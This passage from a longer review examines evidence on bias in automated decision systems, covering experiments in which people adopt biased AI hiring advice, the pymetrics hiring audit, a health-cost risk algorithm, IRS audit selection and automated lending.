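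The correction removes the influence of a characteristic that someone has thought to look for. It would not help a model recognise a missing qualification, choose a sensible cut-off or avoid favouring the second résumé in a pair. These problems depend on how each employer sets up the software, so someone has to test the finished product on the jobs it will screen for. A small employer probably lacks the staff for this and would need its vendor to run the tests, using the employer's own advertisements and settings.

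## Experiments with people who use AI advice

Only 21% of companies reject applicants without human review, according to a 2024 figure cited by Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) in *No Thoughts Just AI*. A model's bias therefore often reaches applicants through a reviewer, who might correct it or pass it on. To find out which, researchers have given people deliberately biased advice and observed how they used it.

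### Biased advice about equally good candidates

Wilson and colleagues analysed 1,526 hiring decisions by 528 Americans recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. For each decision, a participant had four minutes to read five résumés and choose three candidates to interview. Two White men and two Black, Asian or Hispanic men were about equally qualified. The fifth candidate was clearly unqualified, and the researchers discarded any decision in which a participant chose him.

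Participants first chose without help and then made three more decisions with what they believed were an AI system's recommendations. In fact the researchers had set these themselves. One set treated the races equally. A moderately biased set copied the rate at which three real language models had favoured White candidates, or reversed it. A severely biased set recommended both candidates of one race and neither of the other. Since everyone had to choose three of the four qualified men, each choice favoured one race by two to one. The results for well-paid jobs were:

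| Recommendations | How often the AI favoured White candidates | How often participants did |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% |
| Equal | 50% | 49% |
| Moderate bias for White candidates | 74% | 75% |
| Severe bias for White candidates | 100% | 90% |
| Moderate bias against White candidates | 26% | 25% |
| Severe bias against White candidates | 0% | 9% |

People who had shown almost no racial preference without AI advice adopted the AI's preference, whichever race it favoured. They resisted it slightly, and only when the bias was severe.

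The 90% figure makes the outcome sound more extreme than it was, because participants who accepted both recommended White men still had to choose someone else for the third place. Under severe bias, the impact ratio (the other candidates' selection rate divided by the White candidates' rate) was about 0.58, and the lowest ratio the task allowed was 0.5. Under moderate bias, the ratio was 0.71, still below four-fifths.

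Even participants who rated the recommendations as low quality were still 44.6% less likely to favour White candidates for well-paid jobs when the AI was severely biased against those candidates. Some participants first took an implicit association test, which measures how quickly a person links racial groups with high or low status. Their choices followed stereotypes about 13% less, but none of the pairwise comparisons was statistically significant, so this is weak support for bias training.

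The main limitation is that the candidates were equally good. Following the advice didn't mean hiring a worse candidate, and a participant with no other way to break a tie could reasonably use it. The experiment doesn't show that people would pass over a clearly better candidate on an AI's advice.

Biased advice can also counteract a prejudice. *Stereotypical bias amplification and reversal in an experimental model of human interaction* (Allan, Azcona and colleagues, 2025) reports four experiments with 782 people. Recommendations based on gender stereotypes strengthened the stereotypes in people's first impressions. Recommendations that went against the stereotypes eliminated and effectively reversed people's original bias.

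### Errors that remain after the AI is gone

Vicente and Matute (2023), in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, tested whether people keep making an AI's errors after they stop receiving its advice. They showed participants pictures of fictitious tissue samples with dark and light cells. For half the participants, more dark cells than light meant the patient had a disease, and for the other half it meant the patient did not. The rule was easy to apply, and participants had to pass a practice round first.

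A fictitious AI then advised some participants. It classified every kind of sample correctly except those with 40% dark and 60% light cells, which it always got wrong. In the first experiment, with 169 psychology students, participants with the AI misclassified an average of 2.21 of the ten 40/60 samples, compared with 0.69 for those without it. The effect size was 0.59 standard deviations, usually considered medium in psychology. Unlike in the résumé experiment, participants could see the right answer for themselves, but some still followed the AI.

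Two further experiments added a phase with the AI switched off. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias*, Vicente and Matute (2026) later repeated the test with an AI that failed on samples with 60% dark cells. The table gives the error rates on the samples the AI got wrong.

| Experiment | Group | First phase | Second phase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023, 199 people | With AI, then alone | 35% | 18% |
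| | Alone throughout | 6% | 5% |
| 2023, 197 people | With AI, then alone | 37% | 33% |
| | Alone, then with AI | 7% | 37% |
| 2026, 243 people | With AI, then alone | 35% | 24% |
| | Alone throughout | 4% | 6% |

In all three experiments, people who had used the AI kept making its mistakes after they stopped using it, though usually less often. They also tended to apply its error to new samples with equal numbers of dark and light cells, which the rule did not cover. Doing the task alone first did not protect people, whose error rate rose from 7% to 37% when they started using the AI. Most people noticed that the AI made mistakes, including 81% in the second experiment.

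The mistakes in these experiments concern coloured dots, so they are not biases against anyone. Similar mistakes in a hospital would be a bias if, for example, the samples that the AI misread came mostly from one ethnic group. The experiments show that a person can learn a systematic error from software, which is one step in how staff might learn an institution's bias from its tools.

### How a small error grows

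Glickman and Sharot (2024), in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, studied errors that start with people, using experiments with 1,401 participants in total. In the first experiment, 50 people saw sets of twelve faces, each set for half a second, and judged whether the faces were on average more sad or more happy. Half of the sets were sadder, but people answered "sad" 53% of the time. Glickman and Sharot trained an image-recognition model on those answers, and the model answered "sad" 65% of the time.

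Another 50 people then did the task with the model as an adviser. On each trial they gave an answer, saw the model's answer and could change their own. Before they used the model, they had answered "sad" 49.9% of the time. By the last of six blocks of trials, 61% of their first answers were "sad". They gave these first answers before seeing the model's answer for the same faces, so they weren't simply copying it.

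People who saw other people's answers instead of the model's did not drift in this way. One reason is that the human answers were less lopsided than the model's. Another reason is that they were labeled as human. Participants changed their answer 33% of the time when an AI disagreed with them, but only 11% of the time when a person did. Participants who were told that the model's answers came from a person still became more biased, but only to 55% by the last block.

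The model exaggerated the slight bias in its training data because the data were noisy. When Glickman and Sharot trained it on correct labels, changing just enough of them to make 53% "sad", it reproduced the three-point bias. When they trained it on random labels, 53% of them "sad", it answered "sad" every time. If nothing in the faces helps predict the label, a model is right most often by always giving the more common one. A hiring model trained on managers' inconsistent ratings might exaggerate a slight preference for the same reason.

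Glickman and Sharot call this a feedback loop, but they tested only one round of it. They didn't retrain the model on the second group's answers, so the experiment doesn't show whether the bias would keep growing, level off or fade over several rounds.

In one of their experiments, they asked the image generator Stable Diffusion for photographs of financial managers, and 85% of the results showed White men. Participants chose which of six people was most likely to be a financial manager, before and after seeing some of these images for a second and a half at a time. The share of choices that were White men rose from 32% to 38%. Among people who saw abstract patterns instead, the share went from 28% to 27%.

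The same kind of learning can improve people's judgement. In a task where people estimated the direction of moving dots, participants who worked with an accurate algorithm made smaller errors in their own estimates, and those who worked with a biased one became biased. The two algorithms influenced people equally, but participants believed the accurate one had influenced them more.

### Field trials in which AI narrowed a gap

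Wilson and colleagues' participants had little racial bias to begin with, so biased advice could only make their decisions worse. Real recruiters may start out biased. In *Does Artificial Intelligence Help or Hurt Gender Diversity?* (2024), Avery, Leibbrandt and Vecci describe two field experiments they ran on recruitment in the technology sector, where most workers are men. Sapia, which sells the interview software they used, says in *How AI recruitment reduces gender bias in traditionally male-dominated workplaces* that the researchers advertised a real web designer job and invited over 700 people to apply.

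In the first experiment, the gap between women's and men's rates of completing the application was smaller when the assessment used AI. Survey answers suggest this was because women expected less bias from AI than from human evaluators. In the second experiment, evaluators who did not see AI scores rated women lower than men, and giving them the scores closed this gap, according to the abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Might AI boost gender diversity?* (2023). Avery and colleagues found that, in some cases, AI more than doubled the share of women among the top applicants.

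These results fit the laboratory findings if advice pulls people's decisions towards its own pattern. Suppose evaluators working alone rate men $h$ points above women, the AI's scores favour men by $a$ points, and evaluators give the AI a weight of $w$ between 0 and 1. Then

$$\text{final gap} = (1-w)\,h + w\,a$$

If $h$ is 10, $a$ is 2 and $w$ is one half, the gap shrinks from 10 points to 6, even though the AI is biased. If the evaluators have no bias, the same AI creates a one-point gap. Avery and colleagues similarly conclude that their tool would lead to fewer women among potential hires than without AI only if it were substantially biased against women.

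A much larger trial tested AI as an interviewer. Jabarian and Henkel (*Voice AI in Firms*, 2025) randomly assigned 70,000 applicants to an interview with a human recruiter, an AI voice agent, or their choice of the two. The jobs were entry-level customer service roles in the Philippines (ERE, *AI Outperformed Human Interviewers in a New Field Study*, 2025). Human recruiters made every hiring decision, using the interview and a standardised test.

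AI interviews raised the number of job offers by 12%, job starts by 18%, and the number of people still employed after 30 days by 17%, according to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *AI-led job interviews* (2025). The last two figures are nearly equal, so people hired after an AI interview seem to have stayed about as often as other new employees. Recruiters had predicted worse results from the AI.

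Jabarian told Chicago Booth that applicants who spoke to the AI reported gender discrimination half as often as those who spoke to a person. This is encouraging, but it measures what applicants perceived, and offer rates for men and women would be better evidence. The trial also provides little evidence about whether recruiters defer to AI, because the AI collected information but did not recommend anyone.

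Avery, Ip and colleagues (2026), in *A Brave New World of Hiring*, ran a field experiment in which applicants answered interview questions online without an interviewer. They report that human recruiters' assessments of the answers showed several cognitive biases that the AI's did not.

### When reviewers overrule the AI

The formula assumes that evaluators give the AI's view the same weight for every applicant. If they overrule it more readily for one group, review can create a gap that the software did not have, or remove one that it did. Suppose 100 people from each of two groups apply for a job:

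| | Group A accepted | Group B accepted | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unbiased software | 60 | 60 | 1 |
| After reviewers reject 6 of the recommended As and 18 of the recommended Bs | 54 | 42 | 0.78 |
| Biased software | 60 | 45 | 0.75 |
| After reviewers add 4 As and 11 Bs whom it had rejected | 64 | 56 | 0.88 |

The first employer would pass an audit of the software alone and the second would fail it, even though the second ends up treating the groups more equally.

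Both kinds of overruling seem to happen. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (Kaya and Bogers, 2026) describes a study in which reviewers received lists of candidates that the researchers had balanced by gender. Balancing the lists reduced gender bias for some professions but not for others, where the reviewers had strong preferences.

Kaya and Bogers studied professional recruiters at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, where Kaya works. The recruiters search a database of over 180,000 CVs for people to contact about a vacancy. Since 2023, software has first offered them a list of candidates, which they may use or skip. In records of 58,765 vacancies, recruiters who searched without the suggestions made lists that were fairer to men and women than the software's. The fairest lists came from recruiters who went through the software's suggestions and then searched for more people.

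This is some of the best evidence that experienced staff can improve on a biased tool, but the recruiters chose when to use the software, often based on the vacancy's industry and how hard it seemed. The vacancies where they used it may have differed from the others in other ways too. Jobindex also hides candidates' names, photographs and gender from recruiters, so they had little opportunity to favour men or women deliberately. An employer whose reviewers can see names might get a different result.

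How closely reviewers check the advice seems to depend partly on how good they think it is. In most of Vicente and Matute's experiments, the people who made the most errors also rated the AI as more helpful, though they may have rated it highly because they had followed it. Kaya and Bogers cite an experiment by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua in which recruiters made less effort when the AI was better, a problem he called "falling asleep at the wheel". Experienced recruiters did worse than inexperienced ones when the AI was high-quality. If an employer improves its software, reviewers may therefore check less carefully for the mistakes that remain.

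Vicente and Matute suggest that people may also follow AI advice against their own judgement to avoid conflict, or blame if they overrule the AI and turn out to be wrong. Their experiments could not test this because participants had no manager and nothing to lose.

### From fifteen minutes to several years

None of these experiments shows that a learned bias lasts longer than a single session. Vicente and Matute wrote in 2023 that biased recommendations can affect behaviour "in the long term", but they ran the second phase in the same session as the first. The online versions of the 2026 experiments took about 14 minutes. In two of the three comparisons in the table, much of the effect had already disappeared in the second phase. Glickman and Sharot say that nobody yet knows whether the biases they induced last.

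The participants were also mostly students or paid volunteers with no experience of the task. A radiologist who has read thousands of scans has more knowledge to check an AI's advice against than someone who has just learned a rule about coloured cells. But expertise may not be enough to resist biased advice. Vicente and Matute describe a study by Hammaad Adam and colleagues in which biased recommendations strongly influenced how both experts and non-experts responded to mental health emergencies, while people without the advice made unbiased decisions.

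The effects could also be larger at work. Someone who uses a tool every day for three years gets far more exposure to its pattern than any volunteer did. Jobindex recruiters looked at an average of 106 CVs per vacancy, compared with five in the laboratory, and few people could examine that many closely. Employers also rarely learn how a rejected applicant would have performed, so mistakes in rejecting people are hard to notice and unlearn.

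The closest thing to evidence from long practice is a case study by Jethro Kwong and colleagues, cited in Vicente and Matute's 2026 paper. A group of clinicians who repeatedly saw an AI model's predictions changed how they made decisions, apparently without intending to. Kwong and colleagues think the clinicians had guessed what the model relied on. A case study can't rule out other causes, but this one suggests that professionals can learn from a model without anyone trying to teach them.

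There is strong evidence that people copy biased advice while they can see it, and moderate evidence that they repeat some of its errors for a short time afterwards. Whether a biased tool changes an institution's habits for years is an open question. Aylin Caliskan, senior author on the résumé experiment, says in the University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025) that getting real hiring data is "almost impossible". The Jobindex study shows that researchers can get such data when a company takes part.

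### Putting a person in charge of the final decision

The usual remedy for biased software is to require a person to make or approve the decision. The European Union's AI Act demands human oversight of high-risk systems, including many used in hiring. *AI's threat to individual autonomy in hiring decisions*, a Brookings piece by the researchers who ran the résumé experiment, argues that such rules fall short because people cannot adequately detect and correct the biases that enter their decisions. The experiment supports this for hurried reviewers choosing between similar candidates. The Danish records suggest that review can do better when recruiters have time and can search for candidates themselves.

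A warning is the easiest way to strengthen review, but the evidence that it works is mixed. In one of Vicente and Matute's 2026 experiments, a short message that AI can be biased and make mistakes reduced errors on the critical samples from about 30% to 17%. In the next experiment, the same message made almost no difference while the AI was advising, with error rates of 32% and 35%. After the AI was switched off, people who had read the warning made errors 15% of the time, compared with 24% for those who hadn't. Vicente and Matute treat this as a benefit because only the unwarned group did significantly worse than people who had never used the AI. But the difference between the warned and unwarned groups was not significant. They also note the risk that warnings could reduce trust in fair models, as other researchers found with a bias warning.

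Asking reviewers to record their own opinion before they see the AI's would stop them from copying it, but they could still learn its bias. Glickman and Sharot's participants always answered first, and their first answers still drifted toward the AI's bias.

It is also hard to tell whether an overseer has done the job properly. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) points out that people can disagree about what a fair hiring decision would have been, so there may be no correct answer to compare the overseer's decision with. It concludes that, for now, expert testimony is the only workable way to prove that someone deferred too much to a machine.

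That difficulty applies to single decisions, but an employer can learn more from many. If it records both the software's recommendation and the reviewer's decision, it can calculate the impact ratio before and after review and see whether reviewers overrule the software more often for one group. It can also have reviewers judge some applications without the software, to check whether their own decisions are changing. For firmer evidence, it could copy a trial described in *Better Together* (2025), in which recruiters saw an AI's report on randomly chosen applicants, and the managers who later interviewed applicants didn't know which applicants these were.

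## Statistical studies of systems in use

An employer can learn from its own records how its software and recruiters treat applicants, but not what happens when those people apply elsewhere. A vendor that serves many employers can follow applicants from one employer to the next. Pymetrics, a vendor that screened job applicants with online games, gave Bommasani and colleagues its records from December 2018 to December 2022. These cover 4,197,168 applications from 3,372,132 people for 1,746 positions at 156 employers. Pymetrics could require the researchers to delete confidential information but could not veto their findings.

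### How the games became a recommendation

Applicants played 12 or 16 short games meant to measure traits such as willingness to take risks, processing speed and altruism. To build a model for a job, pymetrics compared the gameplay of at least 50 people who already did that job with that of random people from its database. The model gave each applicant a score between 0 and 1, and a score below 0.5 meant "do not recommend". On average, 41.8% of applications scored below 0.5.

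Bommasani and colleagues treat a missing recommendation as a rejection, because the average position drew 2,404 applications and recruiters could hardly have read them all. This is reasonable but inexact, since employers used the scores in different ways and some saw five tiers of applicants instead of two. Bommasani and colleagues cite research in which recruiters with smaller applicant pools still shortlisted 18% to 31% of the people in the bottom half of a ranking.

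### A gap that disappears when positions are pooled

Across all positions combined, the software recommended 58.3% of White applicants, 56.8% of Hispanic applicants, 53.3% of Asian applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants. The impact ratio for Black applicants is 52.5 divided by 58.3, or 0.90, which passes the four-fifths test. Researchers at pymetrics had earlier published a pooled analysis with a similar result.

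Bommasani and colleagues then tested each position separately. For Black applicants, 82 of the 772 positions with enough data on race (10.6%) showed adverse impact. Black applicants sent 39,986 applications to those 82 positions, 25.9% of their total, and nearly 31% of Black applicants applied for at least one of them.

Testing hundreds of positions will produce some false alarms, so the researchers used a statistical correction that limits the expected share of false alarms among flagged positions to 5%. Without it, the number of flagged positions rises from 82 to 136. White applicants faced adverse impact at only four positions.

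The size of the shortfall explains why the pooled figure looks harmless. If the 82 positions had recommended Black applicants at the same rate as the most selected group, another 11,513 of their applications would have succeeded. That is a gap of about 29 percentage points at those positions. Spread over all the applications from Black applicants, however, it comes to only 7.4 points. Adding those points back would raise the pooled rate for Black applicants from 52.5% to about 60%, slightly above the White rate. Pooling therefore diluted a very large gap at a minority of positions with near-equality at the rest. (The benchmark is a demanding one, since the most selected group at a position may owe its lead partly to luck.)

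Grouping positions by occupation hides the problem almost as much. In computing and mathematical jobs, the overall impact ratio for Black applicants was 0.81, just above the threshold, but eight of the 48 positions showed adverse impact.

Asian applicants faced adverse impact at a smaller share of positions (5.3%), but more of them applied, so their total shortfall was larger, at 29,320 applications. Differences between men and women were rare. But when the researchers compared groups defined by both race and sex, they found that 44% of Black women's applications went to positions with adverse impact against Black women.

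None of this required data on anyone's race. The games included no names or schools, and pymetrics tried to remove bias from each model before using it. Pymetrics paid for an outside review of seven models, which confirmed that it took this step during training. One possible explanation is that a job's applicants differed from the people on whom pymetrics had tested the model. Suresh and Guttag's distinction between development and use populations predicts this kind of failure.

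The main weakness in the racial comparison is that only about 40% of applicants stated their race. Bommasani and colleagues expect they undercounted the people affected, which seems right. The percentages are less certain, because applicants who stated their race may have differed from those who didn't.

### Why auditors should test each position

The basic reason to audit positions separately is that a Black applicant rejected by a biased model for an analyst's job gains nothing if another employer's model treats Black warehouse workers well. US employment guidance already calls for assessing employers job by job. New York City's Local Law 144, which requires bias audits of hiring software, is less clear on this. The city's example calculation appears to merge data from several employers, so a vendor with gaps like those at pymetrics could pass an audit.

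Testing each position separately leaves less data for each test. Suppose a model recommends 40% of White applicants and 30% of Black applicants at each of 20 positions, with 50 applicants from each group per position. The impact ratio is 0.75 at every position, but $z$ is only about 1.05 at any one of them, so a position-by-position audit would find no adverse impact. Pooling the positions gives a $z$ of about 4.7.

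An auditor therefore needs to run both calculations, even if the system passes one of them. Pooling can detect a small gap that recurs across many positions, while separate tests can detect a large gap at a few.

### Applicants whom every model rejected

Most people in the data applied for only one position, but more than 500,000 applied for several. Of the 35,712 who applied for exactly four, 10% received no recommendations, compared with 4% of those who applied for exactly ten. The figure for ten is much less certain because it is based on only 522 people, about 21 of whom received no recommendations.

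A simple calculation suggests how surprising these rates are. If every position rejected 41.8% of applicants and each decision were independent, the chance of rejection everywhere would be

$$0.418^4 \approx 3.1\% \qquad\text{and}\qquad 0.418^{10} \approx 0.016\%$$

for four and ten applications. The observed rates are about three times and 250 times as high.

This calculation exaggerates the difference, because some positions are much harder to get than others. Suppose half of applicants choose four positions that each reject 20% of people, and the other half choose four that each reject 63.6%. The average rejection rate is still 41.8% and the decisions are still independent, but 8.3% of people are rejected everywhere instead of 3.1%.

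Bommasani and colleagues allow for this by using the actual rejection rates of the positions each person applied for. In the case of rejection everywhere, their baseline for people who made the same number of applications amounts to

$$P_{\text{baseline}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\;\prod_{j \in A_i}(1-s_j)$$

Here $N$ is the number of applicants, $A_i$ is the set of positions that applicant $i$ applied for, and $s_j$ is the selection rate at position $j$. The formula multiplies the rejection rates each person faced and averages these products across all applicants. Systemic rejection was more common than this baseline for every number of applications the researchers examined, and the difference was far too large to be due to chance.

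Reuse of the same model explains little of the excess. Although 42 models were used for positions at more than one company, very few applicants were screened by the same model at two employers. Most people whom pymetrics rejected repeatedly were rejected by different models.

People who get a job usually stop applying, so those who keep applying may include a disproportionate number whom the software has already rejected. This could also raise the observed rate above the baseline, even if the models' decisions were independent.

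A simulation avoids this problem because the researchers, rather than the applicants, decide how many applications to make. Bommasani and colleagues asked pymetrics to run a random sample of applicants through its models, and obtained results for 939 people and 495 models. Nobody was rejected by every model, and the least successful person was recommended by 52 of them, or about 11%. But if someone with that record applied for ten randomly chosen positions, they would have about a one in three chance of being rejected for all ten.

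Nobody applies for every job on the market, so the researchers also ran a more realistic test. For each applicant, they listed the models that had assessed that person, plus any model that shared at least one applicant with those. Someone who had applied for a bank job, for example, might also be matched with models for other jobs that the bank's applicants had applied for. This expanded the average list from 1.23 models to 145. The researchers then drew models at random from each person's list. The rate of systemic rejection fell below 0.1% after 25 applications, compared with ten if decisions were independent.

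### How much of this is the vendor's doing

Bommasani and colleagues conclude that relying on one vendor produces more uniform outcomes. A plausible reason is that all the models had 12 games in common and pymetrics reused an applicant's results for 330 days. Someone who played badly because of a headache would be judged on those results in every application for most of a year. If they had taken ten unrelated tests instead, the headache would probably have affected only one.

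But people also have lasting traits, which could make employers' decisions correlated even if each employer used a different method. An applicant with slow reactions might do badly on any vendor's test of processing speed, and one who is well organised might impress any recruiter. *Picking on the Same Person* (2022), an earlier paper by several of the same researchers, acknowledges that uniform outcomes can arise without a shared algorithm. Independence is a clear mathematical baseline, but the decisions would not have been independent even if the 156 employers had bought from 156 vendors.

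Bommasani and colleagues reanalysed the correspondence audit in *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers* (Kline, Rose and Walters, 2022) to show that ordinary hiring is closer to independence. They grouped résumés that shared a name and other characteristics, and treated each group as one applicant. The share of these applicants who heard from no employer was close to the share expected if employers decided independently. Among those with four applications, for example, the expected share was 33.3% and the observed share was 28.9%. Across all numbers of applications, the differences were consistent with chance.

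The experiment's design weakens this comparison because it makes independence very likely. Kline and colleagues assigned work histories and other details at random, so an invented applicant had no lasting ability for employers to notice. If an employer required a personality test, the researchers filled in answers that would pass, so the same applicant could not fail repeatedly for being disorganised or slow.

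Almost the only things that stayed constant were the characteristics under study, such as race, sex and age, and these had small effects. Employers contacted 25.1% of applicants with distinctively White names and 23.0% of those with distinctively Black names. If race were the only thing linking an applicant's results, the chance of hearing from none of four employers would be 31.5% for White applicants and 35.2% for Black applicants, an average of 33.3%. Complete independence at the average contact rate gives the same figure. The test could therefore barely detect even real racial discrimination on this scale, so the match provides little information about how often real applicants fail everywhere.

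Researchers could run a better test with the pymetrics records. Some people must have applied for one position just before their 330 days ran out and another just after, playing the games again in between. If their two results agreed much less often than those of people whose scores pymetrics had reused, the reuse would explain part of the excess. If they agreed nearly as often, lasting traits or similar models would be the more likely cause.

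The data also include no measure of job performance. Some of the people rejected everywhere may have been unsuited to every job they applied for, while others may have been good workers who did badly at the games. Repeated rejection is a greater injustice to the second group, but the two groups can't be told apart in the data. The result also doesn't show that monoculture leaves more people jobless, since the same vacancies remain to be filled.

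The study has no records from before the employers adopted pymetrics either, so it can show that a racial gap existed but not that the games caused or widened it. Kline and colleagues' finding that employers discriminated against Black names in at least 7% of jobs can't stand in for those records. It measures unequal treatment of invented applicants with similar qualifications, while the 10.6% at pymetrics measures unequal outcomes among real people whose qualifications may have differed. The two studies also covered different companies and jobs.

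Kline and colleagues found that the fifth of companies that discriminated most accounted for nearly half of the contacts that Black applicants lost. But racial gaps varied little between the outside vendors that ran the companies' hiring websites. They infer that screening algorithms are unlikely to explain why some companies discriminated more than others.

### Health need measured by cost

Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues had an unusually complete view of how one biased algorithm in medicine worked. Their paper, *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), examined commercial software that helps US health systems choose patients for extra care, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. The industry estimates that tools of this kind assess about 200 million Americans a year.

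At the hospital the researchers studied, the system automatically identified patients with scores above the 97th percentile for the program and prompted doctors to consider it for patients above the 55th. The researchers compared the scores of 6,079 Black patients and 43,539 White patients with their medical records. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients had 3.8, so Black patients had to be sicker to get the same score.

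The software predicted how much a patient's care would cost in the coming year, without using race, on the assumption that sicker patients need more expensive care. But care for Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than care for White patients with the same number of chronic conditions, probably because of barriers to getting care and differences in how the health system treated them. The predictions were about equally accurate for both groups, so an auditor who compared them with actual costs would have found almost no bias. Comparing them with how sick patients were would have revealed a lot, and this comparison is more relevant because the program was meant for patients with complex health needs.

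Obermeyer and colleagues estimated that removing the gap would raise the Black share of automatically identified patients from 17.7% to 46.5%. They got this figure by replacing healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until the two groups were equally ill at the margin. This relies on knowing how ill people turned out to be, which no model can know in advance. They also trained new models, and these give a better idea of what a hospital could achieve:

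| What the model predicts | Black share of the highest-risk patients |
|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost, from emergencies and hospital stays | 21.0% |
| Number of active chronic conditions | 26.7% |

Changing the target from cost to chronic conditions nearly doubled the Black share of the highest-risk group, but the new model was somewhat worse at finding expensive patients. Its highest-risk group accounted for 12.1% of all costs, compared with 16.5% for the model that predicted cost. A hospital that mainly wants to save money would lose something by switching.

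Doctors made the final decision for many patients, so they could have corrected the scores. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Choosing at random among patients with similar scores would have given 18.3%, a difference that was not statistically significant. Choosing those with the worst predicted health among patients with similar scores would have given 26.9%. The doctors did little to offset the bias, although administrative rules also affected who could enroll.

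That comparison still doesn't show what the doctors would have done without the software, because they all used it. Before the software, hospitals might have enrolled even fewer Black patients, or more. The study's strongest comparison is with a differently designed algorithm. It shows that the bias was avoidable, but doesn't show that automation introduced it.

After the researchers contacted the software's manufacturer, it repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and confirmed the problem. By one measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. A model that predicted a combination of health and cost reduced this excess by 84%, to 7,758. The researchers and the company planned to build such changes into a future version. This is good evidence that the problem can be fixed, though the 84% comes from a test on past data and doesn't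 measure any change in patients' care.

### How the US tax agency chose whom to audit

The choice of what to predict also mattered in tax enforcement. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) uses automated risk scores to select many returns for audit, and it does not record taxpayers' race. *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* (Elzayn, Smith and colleagues, 2024) analysed about 148 million returns for 2014 and found that the agency audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of other taxpayers.

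The researchers had to estimate race from names and neighbourhoods, so their result is a range. For the lower estimate, they weighted each taxpayer by the probability of being Black. This understates the gap if Black taxpayers face more audits than other people with similar names and neighbourhoods. For the higher estimate, they measured how steeply the audit rate rose with that probability, which overstates the gap if names and neighbourhoods are related to audits for other reasons, such as poverty. They checked both assumptions using about 2.5 million tax records matched to North Carolina voter files, in which people state their own race.

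Most of the gap came from audits of people claiming the Earned Income Tax Credit (EITC), a payment to low- and middle-income workers. By the lower estimate, the IRS audited 3.00% of Black claimants and 1.04% of other claimants. Fortune (2024) reported the same imbalance as shares, with Black taxpayers making 21% of EITC claims but facing 43% of EITC audits. These audits can be costly for people with little money, because the IRS usually withholds the refund until the audit ends, and claimants who don't answer its letters typically lose the credit.

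Elzayn and colleagues wanted to know whether the gap simply reflected who owed more tax. The IRS also audits some taxpayers at random for research, so they could use those results to simulate other ways of choosing. Each method in the table audits the same overall share of EITC claimants:

| How the IRS chooses | Black claimants audited | Other claimants audited |
|---|---|---|
| Actual selection in 2014 | 3.00% | 1.04% |
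| Largest predicted overclaims of credits | 2.84% | 1.09% |
| Largest predicted underpayment of any kind | 0.45% | 1.71% |
| Largest actual underpayment, if the IRS knew it | 0.74% | 1.63% |

The racial gap reverses when audits aim to find all unpaid tax instead of wrongly claimed credits. Black claimants more often made mistakes about which children they could claim, partly because the rules fit some families badly. The largest underpayments usually came from people who hid business income, and they were disproportionately not Black. The IRS's main program for auditing EITC claimants was designed to look for mistakes about credits.

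Whether this counts as bias depends on the purpose of the audits. If the purpose is to collect unpaid tax, the selection is clearly biased. If it is to protect the credit from incorrect claims, some of the gap is justified. But Elzayn and colleagues found that the gap was larger than differences in overclaiming would explain. They suggest that data such as child custody records may predict mistakes less well for Black taxpayers.

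Targeting all unpaid tax would make audits more expensive. An audit costs the IRS about $370 if the return has substantial business income and $23 otherwise. The share of audited EITC returns with such income would rise from 3% to 93%. But the average audit would find $10,164 in underpayments instead of $5,952, so the extra $310 or so per audit looks worthwhile even if the IRS collects only part of the difference. A more serious obstacle is that business audits need experienced staff, whom the agency cannot hire quickly.

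No one has estimated the racial gap under the selection methods the IRS used before it introduced the automated program in 2001. The closest available comparison is with in-person audits, where the racial gap was less than 0.02 percentage points, compared with at least 0.8 points for audits by mail. This doesn't prove that human examiners choose more fairly, because in-person audits involve different taxpayers and issues.

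### What the IRS has changed

The IRS has since accepted that the disparity exists. The Treasury Department's *Letter from the Audit Disparities Fairness Tax Administration Subcommittee* (2024) describes one cause unrelated to predicting race or income. The agency had been selecting a fixed number of cases from some streams of returns, although early filers differ from late filers. It now adjusts the number as returns come in.

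TIGTA, the Treasury's inspector general for tax, reports in *The IRS Reduced Earned Income Tax Credit Examinations in Fiscal Year 2024* (2025) that the IRS also started using a new scoring model for EITC returns in 2024 and developed two machine-learning trials. One looks for invalid claims of all kinds. The other selects EITC returns with questionable business expenses, to test Elzayn and colleagues' proposal. The agency has also worked to fill in parents' missing Social Security numbers, which had made it harder to confirm who a child's parents were. Numbers are still missing more often for Black and Hispanic fathers than for White fathers.

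Old data and weak monitoring had made such problems easier to miss. FedScoop reported that the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, had found that some of the risk scores varied by sex and had not been updated since 2001. GAO's *Tax Enforcement* (2024) also concluded that the IRS might be missing chances to identify the riskiest returns because it used too few performance measures.

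The quickest change was to audit fewer people who claimed the Earned Income Tax Credit. This reduces audits for people of every race but doesn't necessarily make selection fairer. If the IRS had halved its 2014 audit rates for Black claimants and for others, it would have audited 1.50% and 0.52% of them respectively, leaving the ratio unchanged. As of May 2025, the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration found that the IRS had no results yet on whether its changes had reduced the disparity and had not defined what would count as success. The IRS agreed to monitor the demographics of its audits every year.

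### Lending before and after automation

Research on lending comes closer to a direct comparison between software and the people it replaced. During the COVID-19 pandemic, the US government guaranteed loans to small businesses through the Paycheck Protection Program, but private lenders decided which firms to serve. Sabrina Howell and colleagues reported in the *Journal of Finance* in 2024 that Black-owned firms got these loans mainly from online lenders with automated processing, especially in places with more racial hostility. When traditional banks automated their own processing, their lending to Black-owned firms increased.

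This study follows banks before and after they automated, so it is better evidence about the effect of automation than the pymetrics, hospital or tax data. Howell and colleagues attribute the improvement partly to removing human bias and partly to practical changes, such as making small loans cheaper to process. But the lenders bore no credit risk, so their software didn't have to predict who would repay. An ordinary loan model has to make that prediction, and it can underestimate one group's ability to repay.

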